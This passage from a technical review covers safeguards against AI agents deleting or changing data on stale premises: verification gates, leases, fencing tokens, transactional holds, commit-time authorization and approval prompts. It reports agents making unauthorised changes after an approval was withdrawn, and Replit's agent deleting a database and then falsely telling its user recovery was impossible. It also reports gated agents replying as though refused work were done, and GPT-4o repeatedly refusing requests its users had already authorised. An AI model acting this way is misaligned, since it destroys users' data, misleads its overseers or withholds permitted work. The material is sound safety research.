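If both reads go to the same outdated replica, the second will almost certainly repeat the first. Suppose the second read also misses nine out of ten of the references that the first missed. Two confirmations then leave a risk of about 0.1%, hardly less than after one confirmation. An agent that treats the two reads as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than fifteen. It would be better to query the central store or look for a different kind of evidence, such as the list of running jobs.

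An agent with many stored facts must choose which to check. According to Wu and colleagues, checking a fact helps little when the agent is already nearly sure whether it holds. Their method, ERRAND, therefore checks doubtful facts that the agent uses often, and also gathers evidence from the agent's ordinary work. With up to 12 checking actions per 100 steps, an agent using Qwen3-8B succeeded in 71.9% of the relevant steps with ERRAND, compared with 61.9% when it checked eagerly without considering the effort involved. With no limit on checks, ERRAND used 11.0% of its steps for checking, while eager checking used 70.7%.

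This approach suits everyday knowledge but could neglect rare disasters. A fact that matters once a year gets a low priority because the agent seldom uses it, even if that one use is to decide on an irreversible deletion. The priority should also depend on the size of the possible loss.

### AMV-Guard

Wang and colleagues turned their analysis into a program called AMV-Guard, which sits between an agent and its tools. For each proposed action that would change something, AMV-Guard lists the premises the action depends on and estimates how likely each is to be wrong. It then runs the check with the highest value, updates its estimates and repeats until no check is worth running. It allows the action only if the remaining risk is low enough, and blocks it if a required premise is unknown and can't be checked.

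The estimates start from the agent's own confidence but also use the age and source of a memory and whether other evidence contradicts it. In a test that covered only each agent's initial proposal, the gate let harmful actions through in 65.8% of cases when it relied on raw confidence and in none when it used estimates trained on past cases.

The main test took place in ToolSandbox, a simulated set of phone tools for contacts, messages and settings, with 640 cases that the researchers ran three times:

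| Method | Harmful actions that passed the gate | Harmful actions overall | Cases with an allowed action | Average cost of checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always act | 66.67% | 68.75% | 100% | 0 |
| run every available check | 23.67% | 28.02% | 62.67% | 1.98 |
| choose all checks in advance | 0% | 6.82% | 38.83% | 1.84 |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 7.03% | 44.17% | 1.22 |

Running every check still let many harmful actions through, because that method didn't account for the risk that remained after the checks. AMV-Guard prevented those actions with about 38% less checking.

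AMV-Guard allowed an action in only 44.17% of cases because the researchers had changed the simulated world so that two thirds of the original proposals were harmful. It let through every safe proposal, and some others after the agent had revised them. Another 31.83% of cases ended without any action, usually because none was needed any more, and 24.00% ended in a refusal.

The gap between 0% and 7.03% matters more. The figure for the gate excludes 40 cases, 6.25% of the total, in which the agent had chosen the wrong action or misunderstood the request from the start. These cases probably account for most of the overall harm. A gate that checks whether an action's premises hold won't necessarily block an action the user never wanted, such as the one in the PocketOS case.

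The 0% also applies only to tools that AMV-Guard had rules for. With unfamiliar tools, data formats or phrasing, it missed some premises, and harmful actions passed the gate in 8 to 15% of cases. In AppWorld, another simulated set of apps, a simplified version let harmful actions through in 7.89% of cases, compared with 18.95% without a gate. But it also blocked nearly 30% of safe proposals, and the agent's task success fell from 35.5% to 28.0%.

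### When the numbers are guesses

All such calculations depend on the probability and cost of a rare disaster, and nobody knows either. In the worked example, if the chance of a false premise is 0.2% instead of 2%, the artifact value at which a check becomes worthwhile rises from $410 to about $3,250, so an agent would delete a $2,000 artifact without checking. Even careful records may not settle which figure is right, since a team that deletes 100 artifacts would expect two errors at 2% and probably see none at 0.2%.

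Errors in the estimated loss can do just as much damage. Wang and colleagues kept the actions and evidence the same and changed only the size of the loss. With a high loss, AMV-Guard checked 62.8% of cases and let no harmful actions through. With a medium loss, it checked 15.8%, and its rate of harmful actions was 64.2%. Someone who enters a medium loss for deleting an irreplaceable dataset would lose most of the protection. The simulators also leave out damage to a company's reputation and harm that appears only later.

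Set-based methods forbid a deletion if it would be unsafe in any possible state of the system that the agent hasn't ruled out, even an unlikely one, so nobody has to put a number on the harm. SafeCommit still relies on past cases to rule out states, but a team could write a short list of dangers by hand and require the agent to rule out each one with evidence. The team has to accept more refusals, and it remains exposed to dangers that nobody listed.

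An even simpler approach is a fixed rule, such as the checks Althoubi describes, which block any action that can't be verified. Althoubi distinguishes a clean failure, where nothing happens and the agent can try again, from a silent one, where the wrong thing happens unnoticed. A rule that turns silent failures into clean ones can be worthwhile even if nobody can estimate how often it will help.

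Rules also depend on estimates, even if they don't state them. In the worked example, requiring a check before every deletion makes sense only if a wrong deletion usually costs more than $410. An unnecessary check on a worthless artifact costs at most $7.80, including false alarms, while skipping the check on a $50,000 artifact costs an extra $942 on average, so a team that can't tell which kind of artifact it has should require the check. If the artifact might be worth more than $92,200, a confirmation from this check isn't enough to justify deleting it.

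## Locking, delaying and undoing actions

In some systems, an agent that has just confirmed that an artifact is unused can stop anyone from using it until the deletion commits. In others, the agent can delay the deletion until every user has had time to object, or make sure someone can restore the data afterwards.

### Locks and leases

A lock gives one party control of a resource until that party releases it. Suppose every worker has to take the artifact's lock before registering a reference. An agent that holds the lock can read a reference count of zero and spend 30 seconds on inference, and the count will still be zero when it deletes the artifact. But if the agent crashes while holding the lock, the workers can't register references until someone removes the lock by hand.

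A lease is a lock that expires. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed using them for workstations that keep copies of files from a shared server. During a lease of, say, ten seconds, the server lets nobody change the file without the workstation's approval, so the workstation can use its copy without contacting the server. Anyone who wants to change the file has to wait until each leaseholder approves or its lease expires. After a crash, the server delays all changes for as long as the longest lease it had granted.

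Ten seconds was long enough for that file server, but an agent's lease has to last from the read until the write commits. The agent can't use the whole term either. If the server grants a lease of tₛ seconds, the holder can safely rely on it for

t = tₛ − d − ε

where d is the time the grant takes to reach the holder and ε allows for differences between their clocks. A five-minute lease easily covers 30 seconds of inference, but if the agent crashes just after getting it, the workers wait for nearly five minutes. A lease that covered an approval requested on Friday and given on Monday would block them all weekend.

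Clock errors can also break the lease's guarantee. If the server's clock runs fast or the holder's runs slow, the server may let someone else change the file while the holder still relies on its lease. A slow server clock or a fast holder clock only causes extra messages.

### Fencing tokens

A leaseholder may not notice that its lease has expired. Kleppmann (2016) describes a program that pauses while holding a lease, for example because its garbage collector is running, and then carries on as if no time had passed. An agent pauses in much the same way when its model provider is slow to reply. With the artifact and a 60-second lease, this could happen:

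| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | the agent gets the lease, with token 33 |
| 12:00:05 | the agent reads a count of zero references |
| 12:00:10 | the agent pauses |
| 12:01:00 | the lease expires |
| 12:01:05 | a worker gets the lease, with token 34, and registers a reference |
| 12:01:30 | the agent wakes and sends its delete, with token 33 |

Without the tokens, the delete would succeed and the worker's job would lose its data. Checking the lease just before sending the delete doesn't fully prevent this, because the agent can pause between the check and the delete, or the network can delay the command. Kleppmann cites a GitHub incident in which packets arrived about 90 seconds late.

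A fencing token is a number that the lock service increases each time it grants the lease. Every write includes the token, and the store rejects a write if it has already processed one with a higher token. In the example, the store has already processed the worker's write with token 34, so it rejects the delete. The etcd project, whose software many systems use for locking, provides two small programs that demonstrate the fault and this solution.

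The store has to compare the tokens itself, and many services that agents use cannot do this. The store also can't detect a new lease until it receives a request with the new token. If the worker had taken the lease but not yet written anything, the store would have accepted the agent's late delete. The same would happen if the references were in a separate system, since only that system would have received token 34. To prevent this, the worker can send its token to the artifact's store before relying on the artifact. The worker will then find out if the artifact is already gone. If it isn't, the store will reject the agent's late delete.

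Kleppmann distinguishes locks that save effort from locks that keep data correct. The store should check tokens if a lock protects the only copy of a dataset, but not every lock needs this protection. If a lock only stops two agents from running the same report, an occasional failure costs a few cents.

### Why locks and retries suit agents badly

In the Kubernetes case from the opening section, agent A repaired services that ran a bad image while agent B copied that image into a new canary. Lyu and colleagues, who built CoAgent, ran the same two tasks under several forms of coordination. They also tested nine other pairs of office and Kubernetes tasks, with ten trials for each pair:

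| Method | Time in the canary case | Canary's image | Average speed over all ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| one agent after the other | 50.2 s | good | 1 |
| no coordination | 31.8 s | bad | about 1.5 |
| locking | 53.1 s | good | 1.04 |
| abort and retry | 63.7 s | good | 0.93 |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | good | 1.4 |

Under locking, an agent has to lock everything it reads, and agents read a lot. Agents A and B both started by looking through much of the cluster. A then needed to change a service that B had locked, while B needed to add a canary to the list that A had locked, so neither could continue. After about 16 seconds, the system made B give up its locks and start again, and the run took slightly longer than doing the tasks in turn. Across all the pairs, there were 0.81 such deadlocks per trial.

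Abort and retry lets agents work without locks. Before an agent commits, the system checks whether anything the agent read has since been changed. If so, the agent starts over. Agent B had read the whole list of services, so each of agent A's three repairs counted as a conflict, and B lost about 32 seconds of work. On average, this method caused 0.95 aborts per trial and used 1.83 times as many tokens as running the agents one after another.

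Lyu and colleagues chose the second task in each pair to conflict with the first, so their figures measure how much overhead conflicts add, not how often they happen. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* found much lower overhead for retries. Checking for conflicts at commit added about 8% to token use in one workload and made no clear difference in others, while locking raised token use by a factor of up to 1.6 with GPT-4o and 2.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Retries probably added less overhead because each one repeated a single step in those tests, whereas B had to repeat a whole task. Engineers can limit the overhead of both methods by applying them only to the last check and the write, as ShiftGuard does with its database locks.

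When an agent changes a service in a live Kubernetes cluster, the change takes effect at once, and aborting the agent doesn't reverse it. A database, by contrast, can keep a transaction's changes private until it commits and discard them if it aborts.

### Notify and repair

CoAgent lets agents keep working and tells them about changes that may affect them. When they start, it gives them a fixed order, and it aims for the result they would have produced by running one at a time in that order. It has three rules:

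- **Reads.** An agent sees the changes of agents before it in the order, as far as they have made them, but not the changes of agents after it.
- **Notices.** If an earlier agent changes something that a later agent has read, CoAgent adds a notice to the later agent's prompt. The later agent decides whether the change matters and redoes only the affected steps.
- **Order of writes.** If two agents' writes to the same object arrive in the wrong order, CoAgent undoes the later agent's write, applies the earlier agent's, and then deals with the later one again.

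Notices go only from earlier agents to later ones. Suppose one agent must set x to half of y, and another must set y to half of x. If each received a notice about the other's write, both would keep recalculating forever. With a fixed order, the first agent sets x once, the second recalculates y after the notice, and both stop.

In the canary case, A came first. When A repaired the service, CoAgent notified B, which reread the service and saw that only the canary's image depended on the old value. B corrected the image with one command, 6.4 seconds after A's change. Across all ten pairs, CoAgent used 15% more tokens than running the agents one after the other.

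The method depends on the model judging each notice correctly. In 5 of 100 trials, an agent received the notice but misjudged its relevance. With so few trials, the true rate could be as high as 11%. The agents ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model, so a stronger one might do better. CoAgent also assumes that every change goes through its own tools. If an engineer edits the cluster from a terminal, no agent gets a notice.

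Judging every notice correctly still wouldn't repair an irreversible deletion, because the notice may arrive after the data is gone. CoAgent therefore requires each tool that changes something to have an inverse. Before the tool acts, it saves whatever the inverse will need; for example, a tool that drops a database first copies all its tables and rows. This works for a wide range of configuration changes. In a separate test on 71 Kubernetes tasks, a tool-building agent created twelve tools that changed the cluster, all with a working inverse.

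CoAgent uses these inverses to correct the order of writes while agents are running. It deletes the saved copies once the agent's session commits, so an engineer who finds out the next morning that the agent dropped the wrong database can't use them to restore it. Some actions, such as sending an email or making a payment, have no inverse, so CoAgent blocks them until every earlier agent has committed.

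### Holding back irreversible effects

Waiting is also central to *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026). In its example, an agent reserves a hotel, a flight and a car, then emails a confirmation. If the flight falls through, the agent can cancel the hotel, perhaps for a fee. Undoing a step with a second action like this is called compensation, but it can't recall the email. Atomix makes the reservations immediately but holds the email. If a step fails, it cancels the reservations in reverse order and discards the email.

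Atomix has to determine when earlier work can no longer affect the held action. It groups related tool calls into a transaction and gives each transaction a number, e. Before the transaction can commit, the runtime seals it, which means that it can't read or change anything further. For each resource r, Atomix also keeps a frontier. The frontier reaches e once all transactions with lower numbers that touch r have finished. A transaction can commit only when

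frontier(r) ≥ e

for every resource that it has read or may change. Atomix aborts the transaction if an earlier one has changed something it read.

For the artifact, suppose a worker's job is transaction 7 and the agent's deletion is transaction 8. The agent reads a reference count of zero and issues the delete, which Atomix holds. Job 7 then registers a reference and finishes. The frontier reaches 8, but the agent's count is out of date, so Atomix aborts the deletion and never sends it to the store. If the job that needs the artifact is transaction 9 instead, the deletion goes first. Job 9 then has to start again, and the artifact will be gone.

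Mohammadi and colleagues tested whether messages got out when they shouldn't have. They created 500 cases in which a transaction had to be abandoned, for reasons such as a failed tool, a timeout or an outdated read:

| Method | Messages wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| no transactions | 500 |
| compensation | 400 |
| replay from a saved checkpoint | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the message wrongly labelled | 300 |

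Every method also delivered all 500 messages it should have sent. Two older techniques matched Atomix's zero but needed 30 to 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. Atomix had less of an advantage in recovering from faults. When 30% of tool calls failed in simulated customer-service tasks, it completed 57% of tasks cleanly and checkpoint replay completed 53%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other methods completed at most 7%.

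As the last row of the table suggests, the main risk is that Atomix relies on developers to label each action correctly. A single label for "delete file" could be right for a folder that keeps old versions and wrong for one that doesn't. Atomix also can't control calls that bypass it. And if a transaction includes two irreversible actions, the second may fail after the first has succeeded.

### Anomalies between agents that share state

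In March 2026, Yu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective*, wrote that nobody had formally defined consistency for agents that share a memory. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* now distinguishes five ways in which it can fail:

| Anomaly | What happens |
|---|---|
| stale generation | an agent reads a value, another agent changes it during the first one's inference, and the first commits anyway |
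| phantom tool | an agent plans to use a tool, but someone removes the tool before the agent acts |
| causal cascade | an agent relies on another agent's result, which the system later withdraws |
| tool-effect reordering | the system carries out an agent's actions in a different order from the one intended |
| split view | two agents read different values of the same item from different replicas |

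The paper's example of stale generation is an agent that reads a trip date of 14 June and starts preparing a flight booking. The user moves the trip to 21 June in the meantime, and the agent books the 14th. Formally, agent i's action is a stale generation if some other agent j wrote a different value to something i had read, and

read time of i < write time of j < write time of i

The paper includes a computer-checked proof that its detector flags every such case in a log and nothing else. But a flagged case isn't always a mistake, since the change may be harmless rather than invalidating. When researchers gave agents the newer value, the share that changed their decision ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the agent's role. The paper also reproduces a real bug in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, in which one update silently overwrote another.

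A detector can only use what the log contains. Suppose a log shows that a worker registered a reference to an artifact at 12:00:10 and that an agent deleted the artifact at 12:00:30. Unless the log also records whether the agent received the update, nobody can tell whether the agent ignored the reference or never learned of it. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such gaps matter, using 398 pairs of runs in which one run broke a rule and the other followed it. Removing one kind of evidence, such as whether a message had arrived, left identical records in 328 pairs. Restoring it made the two runs distinguishable in 321 of those pairs.

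In 360 logs of ordinary agent runs, Yu and colleagues found 43 with violations. In most of these, the agent relied on an unsupported assumption, for example by promising delivery after a stock query had failed. Some of the logs came from a collection of failed tasks, so 43 in 360 isn't a typical rate. Their tool can also block a bad write, but only before it commits.

### Disable, wait, delete

Locks, notices and held transactions protect only users that the system knows about, so they don't protect a script on somebody's laptop that reads the artifact without registering a reference. To find such users, an agent can disable the artifact before deleting it, for example by blocking all access. If a job then fails, an operator restores access and keeps the artifact. Otherwise, the agent deletes it after a long enough wait.

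How long is enough depends on two quantities. Let S be the greatest staleness, the longest time for which anyone can keep using an old copy of the artifact after the agent disables it. Let U be the longest interval between one user's uses. In the worst case, a job uses an old copy just before time S and notices nothing. It next needs the artifact up to U later. By then the old copy has expired, so the job fails and gives the first warning. The wait W must therefore satisfy

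W > S + U

with some extra time for a person to notice the failure and restore access.

If cached copies last up to an hour and every job runs at least once a day, the agent should wait more than 25 hours. A quarterly job can go about 92 days between runs, so even a 30-day wait could end in data loss. Kubernetes can correctly mark such a job's storage as unused while the job is idle, even though the next run will need it.

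Waiting for S ensures that nobody still relies on an old copy. Sometimes that is enough. When Gray and Cheriton's server has to change a widely shared file, it can stop renewing the leases, wait for them to expire and then make the change. A deletion also has to wait for U, because a user who needs the artifact only occasionally won't otherwise find out in time. U is often unknown. Access logs show the longest interval so far, but a job that runs once a year may not appear in them at all, so it helps to contact the artifact's owner as well.

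Disabling can also cause harm, since a failed job may cause an outage for customers. It is still much better than deletion, because the operator can end the outage by restoring access.

### Deleted data that returns

If the wait is shorter than the greatest staleness, a deletion can also fail in the opposite way, with the data coming back. In the database Cassandra, replicas that were offline during a deletion have to learn about it later. As Apache Cassandra's *Tombstones* explains, the database therefore doesn't remove the data straight away but adds a deletion marker, or tombstone, which it copies to the other replicas. By default, it keeps the marker for at least ten days. If a replica is away for longer, this can happen:

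| | Replica 1 | Replica 2 | Replica 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| before the deletion | data | data | data |
| after the deletion, with replica 3 offline | data and marker | data and marker | data |
| after ten days and a clean-up | nothing | nothing | data |
| after replica 3 returns | data | data | data |

When replica 3 returns, the other replicas no longer have a record of the deletion. Replica 3's old data looks like new data that they have missed, so Cassandra copies it to them. If the deleted entry gave a former employee access to a system, that person has access again.

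AxonOps, which provides tools for Cassandra, recommends keeping markers for longer than the longest expected downtime plus the interval between repairs, in which replicas compare and correct their data. This has the same form as the waiting rule. If markers last ten days and repairs run weekly, a replica can safely be offline for less than three days. DataStax's *How is data deleted?* also advises running a repair whenever a replica recovers. That helps only while another replica still has the marker. After that, engineers have to discard the returning replica's data and copy it again from the others.

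### Plans that expire when the state changes

Terraform can save a plan to a file so that someone can review it before Terraform carries it out. According to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, the file contains the final planned changes. But the system may change between the review and the execution.

Terraform checks a saved plan against the current state file before applying it. According to a reply to kansberry's *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* on HashiCorp's forum, each state file has a "lineage", which identifies the series of files it belongs to, and a "serial", which rises with each new version. The saved plan records both, and Terraform refuses to apply the plan if either differs from the current state file. If an agent makes a plan on Friday and an engineer approves it on Monday, Terraform will therefore reject it if another Terraform run changed the state file over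 the weekend.

Like other version checks, this one can reject a plan when nothing important has changed, as another forum thread, *Showing what has changed on stale plan*, points out. For example, someone may have changed only Terraform's own records. The check can also miss important changes, because the serial tracks the state file and not the cloud resources. If a new job starts using a database over the weekend, the state file stays the same, and Terraform will still carry out a plan to destroy the database.

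In Grigorev's case, the check would have helped only if the agent had saved its plan before replacing the state file. Terraform would then have refused to apply the plan, because the production file would have had a different lineage. A plan made after the replacement would have passed the check.

### Soft deletion and backups

With soft deletion, a service hides deleted data but keeps it for a set period, during which an operator can restore it. This automates disabling and waiting, so the same rule applies to the length of the wait. It protects the data only if every way of deleting uses soft deletion, which wasn't the case at Railway before the PocketOS incident. The agent also must not have permission to permanently delete the hidden data or shorten the period.

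Soft deletion doesn't necessarily protect against overwriting. If an agent replaces a good file with a bad one, only a service that keeps earlier versions can restore the good one. Vanlightly recommends versioned data, a log of every operation, and backups that the agent can read but not change.

In the Terraform and PocketOS cases, the deletion also removed the backups that the customers could reach. To avoid this, the operator can keep backups in a separate account and never give the agent that account's credentials. Even then, restoring a nightly backup can lose up to a day of work. It can also bring back things that people have properly deleted since the backup, such as the former employee's access, just as a returning Cassandra replica can.

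Someone other than the agent should be in charge of the recovery. Vanlightly argues that an agent with a wrong view of the system may make the damage worse by trying to repair it. The agent may also wrongly conclude that recovery is impossible. After Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's production database, it told him the data could not be restored, but he tried anyway and got it back.

### What can't be undone

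A backup doesn't help once information has reached someone who shouldn't have it. If an agent publishes a password, the operator can remove the page and change the password, but can't undo anything an intruder did in the meantime. If it publishes medical records, there is no equivalent of changing the password. An agent also can't take back an email that someone has read. It can send a correction, but the recipient may already have acted on the first message.

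Deleting an encryption key can be just as final. The encrypted data may still exist, with several backups in separate accounts, but nobody can read it without a copy of the key.

Disabling a key and waiting before deleting it shows whether anyone still needs it, because anyone who does will notice that it has stopped working. A message or a disclosure can't be disabled as a test. The runtime can hold it for ten minutes, but this helps only if a person or a program checks it during that time.

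## Which checks to require, and who should carry them out

Four parties can check whether a deletion is safe: the model, the runtime, the service that owns the data, and a human approver. They have different information and fail in different ways.

| Who checks | Best case | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| the model | notices a danger that nobody wrote a rule for | doesn't know about the latest change, or refuses work that the user has authorised |
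| the runtime | applies the same rule to every call, whatever the prompt contains | enforces a record that is wrong or out of date |
| the service that owns the data | tests the premises in the same step as the write | can't test a premise that is in another system or that nobody listed |
| a human approver | knows whether anyone wants the deletion at all | approves out of habit, or approves a situation that changes before the commit |

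### The model's own caution

Strong models respond well when they learn of a change, but they often don't look for one. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, gave five models eighteen tasks on small local services. The prompt allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. In the main runs, the owner withdrew the approval or altered a condition while the agent was at work. The agent then got no signal, got a notice, or could query a status tool. The table shows how many of 36 runs ended with an unauthorised change:

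| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |

Claude Fable 5 followed the same pattern as Sonnet, but its provider's safety filter blocked many of its runs. Some of the unannounced changes were impossible to detect, but the agents' ordinary read tools would have revealed 14 of them. In those 14 cases, GPT still made an unauthorised change in 8 and Sonnet in 9. With the status tool, GPT checked after the change in 34 of 36 runs and Sonnet in only 12.

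Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that the way developers train and test agents discourages such checks. One benchmark scores agents only on the final state of a database, so an agent that guesses the right record gets the same score as one that looked it up. Some web benchmarks give an agent that stops the same score, zero, as one that leaks a credit card number.

Their alternative is informed abstention. Before a call runs, the agent or its runtime blocks it, names what is missing and chooses a way to continue:

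- If the request lacks a detail, such as which of two employees named Sarah should get a bonus, the agent asks for that detail.
- If the agent can't confirm the state, it makes one limited check and hands the task to a person if the doubt remains.
- If nobody has authorised this particular action, the agent describes the action and its effects and asks for approval.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested seven models on 120 hazardous requests and 24 that the user had explicitly authorised. Each cell below gives the share of hazardous requests blocked, followed by the share of authorised requests carried out:

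| Model | No policy | Policy in the prompt | Runtime checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |

The prompt contained a mild policy that told the model to avoid guessing and to make sure the user wanted to go ahead with sensitive operations. GPT-4o carried out only one of the 24 authorised requests, because it kept asking users to confirm what they had already confirmed. An agent like this is nearly useless, and people learn to click "yes" to its questions without reading them.

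The runtime checks explain only part of the recovery. The prompt in that condition also included an instruction not to ask again after a user had confirmed, and this instruction alone may have prevented many needless refusals.

### Enforcing recorded state in the runtime

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested separately the effects of showing an agent the task state and of enforcing it. A simulated user gave the agent a procurement plan, then asked for the plan's steps out of order over 44 turns, cancelling one step and changing what others depended on. The agent had to carry out each step once, unless the user ordered a repeat. Several requests were traps. In one, the user mentioned a finished step with a new order number but did not tell the agent to repeat it.

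The researchers varied only how the task's state reached the agent. It had the conversation alone, an accurate checklist, or an instruction each turn such as "already done". In the strictest version, a gate also refused any action that the recorded state ruled out. An episode counted as a success only if the agent handled every step correctly. With ten-step plans and 128 episodes per cell, the success rates were:

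| How the state reached the agent | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| conversation only | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| accurate checklist | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| instruction each turn | 84% | 88% | 68% |
| enforcement | 98% | 95% | 98% |

An accurate record in the prompt was therefore not enough, as in the file-lock experiment by Mouseli and Moayedi. Enforcement helped the weaker model most. For Qwen3-235B, the advantage of enforcement over instructions came partly from the scoring, which counted a refusal as an execution if it quoted an order number. Under a more lenient count, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

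Outside this test, the benefit depended on the kind of mistake. On airline customer-service tasks, a gate built from the airline's policy raised Qwen3-235B's success from 39% to 54%. It made no difference for Qwen3.6-35B. Only 3.5% of that model's episodes contained a policy violation the gate could catch. On PM-Bench, an agent must recognise from free text that something it planned earlier is now due. A gate that enforced another model call's judgment of what was due blocked about 22 of Qwen3.6-35B's choices per run, and 17 of those were correct. Success fell to 55%, compared with 63% for the conversation alone.

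A gate also enforces any errors in the recorded state it checks against. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted that state, the success rate fell from 98% to 72% with about 0.8 errors per episode, and to 6% with 6.5 errors per episode. A runtime that blocks or allows deletions based on a cached reference count has the same weakness, so it needs to update its record only on evidence from the store.

In 70 of the 86 cases where the gate refused a step with the smaller model, the agent's reply read as though the work was done. Telling the agent about the refusal in the same turn eliminated this. The gate also checked whether a step was allowed, not whether anyone wanted it. In a version with real tools, an agent asked for a blocked step sometimes carried out the prerequisites unprompted and then the step, and the gate allowed every call. It would probably have allowed the PocketOS deletion too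 if the record had shown the volume as unused.

### What approvers notice

A person can catch an unwanted deletion, but only by paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so a separate experiment is more informative. Each of 1,053 paid testers got one clearly dangerous command among ordinary prompts, and only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after fifty or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

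Anthropic was justifying a decision to replace most prompts with this classifier. The testers also weren't risking their own code, and people may be more careful with their own production database. Still, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) supports the same conclusion. User review played a part in 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

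Better approval prompts help considerably. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers judge twelve requests each. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems fine unless the approver knows where the file came from.

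| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| a short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| the exact command details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| the same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The difference between the last two rows could be chance. Even the best version let through nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests and took twice as long as the short description. For a deletion, the prompt could at least show whether anyone can restore the data, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) proposes.

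Approvers should also get fewer prompts. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans they were shown, compared with 3% of individual commands, so they do scrutinise some decisions. If only irreversible calls needed approval, a session with 300 calls would produce two or three prompts, assuming the 0.8% rate in Anthropic's earlier sample. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that experienced users already use automatic approval and interrupt the agent more often. But a deletion that takes nine seconds is over before a user can interrupt it.

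### Approvals that lapse before the commit

An approver judges a description that the agent made earlier, so an approval can become outdated like any other observation. The approver can also withdraw the approval. Suppose an engineer approves the deletion of an artifact at version 17 on Friday, then withdraws the approval on Sunday. On Monday the artifact is still at version 17, so a version check passes and the store deletes the artifact despite the withdrawal.

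Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorization to prevent this. At the moment of the commit, the service must have one complete justification for the exact action:

- the approval is still in force;
- the facts it depended on still hold;
- any steps that had to come first are complete;
- the request matches the approved action, target and contents;
- nobody has cancelled the part of the workflow that sent it.

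All five must belong to the same approval. Suppose approval A covers version 7 of a record and remains live. The record moves to version 8, and someone gives approval B for that version but later withdraws it. Software that checks separately for a live approval and for an approval of the current version will find A for the first check and B for the second, although no live approval covers version 8.

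Santos-Grueiro found 17 published security advisories, 13 of them about the agent product OpenClaw, in which an approval failed to cover what the agent did. In twelve, the product did more than the person had approved, such as running a command with hidden arguments, even though nothing had changed since the approval. In the other five, something changed after the approval. For example, a user approved running a script, and someone rewrote it before the agent ran it.

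LangChain's approval step and the coding agent OpenHands don't reread the approval policy or outside state before they run an approved call. OpenAI's Agents SDK ties an approval decision to the call and its arguments, which guards against swapping in a different call or arguments but not against a change in the system. In LangChain tests where a fact changed while the agent waited for approval, all 28 writes went through without valid authority. A version with checks at the tool and the service refused all 28. Santos-Grueiro judged each write from the owners' logs alone and added the checks without modifying LangChain.

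Agents could continue the task after a refusal. In twelve coding runs with stronger models, the owner silently withdrew permission to publish to production. After the service refused, the agents published to a separately approved staging area in eleven runs and stopped in one. Without the check, the agents published to production in all twelve runs, and their code passed its tests.

When the approval is stored in another system, that system issues a single-use permit that expires within seconds, and the service uses up the permit as part of the write. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, checking the approval, issuing the permit and using it took 47 to 57 milliseconds in total. An unused permit still works until it expires, even if the approval has been withdrawn. A longer expiry time allows for more network delay but also leaves more time for a write to go through after the approval is withdrawn.

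Standing permissions can last much longer. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Always-On Agents* that a stored credential can keep giving an agent access long after the user meant it to end. Copilot CLI and Codex let users grant broader permission for a session or longer. This reduces prompts, but one click then approves actions in system states that nobody has seen yet.

### Rules in products, cloud services and law

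Claude Code's documentation is detailed enough to show which faults its rules address. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes the first four rules below, and Anthropic's *Tools reference* the last two:

| Rule | What it addresses |
|---|---|
| block mass deletion in cloud storage and Terraform's destroy command by default | permission |
| block the deletion of a resource holding data that the agent didn't create in the session and the user didn't name | permission |
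| block a forced recursive delete if its target is a variable whose value the classifier can't determine | wrong target |
| run `git status` before a command that would discard uncommitted work | stale observation |
| apply an edit to a changed file only if the quoted text matches the current contents exactly and unambiguously | stale observation |
| don't count a truncated read as having read the file | partial view |

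The first four apply in auto mode, where the classifier replaces most prompts. Under these rules, the classifier should have stopped the Terraform command in Grigorev's case, and possibly the deletions of home folders.

Most of the longer list concerns permissions. The classifier also doesn't receive tool results, which protects it from malicious text in files and web pages. This means it can't check whether the last query returned zero references or three, unless the operator adds a program that passes this on. It enforces limits that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push", but these can disappear when the runtime shortens the prompt. To guarantee a limit, the operator has to write a deny rule, which the software enforces whatever the prompt contains, according to Anthropic.

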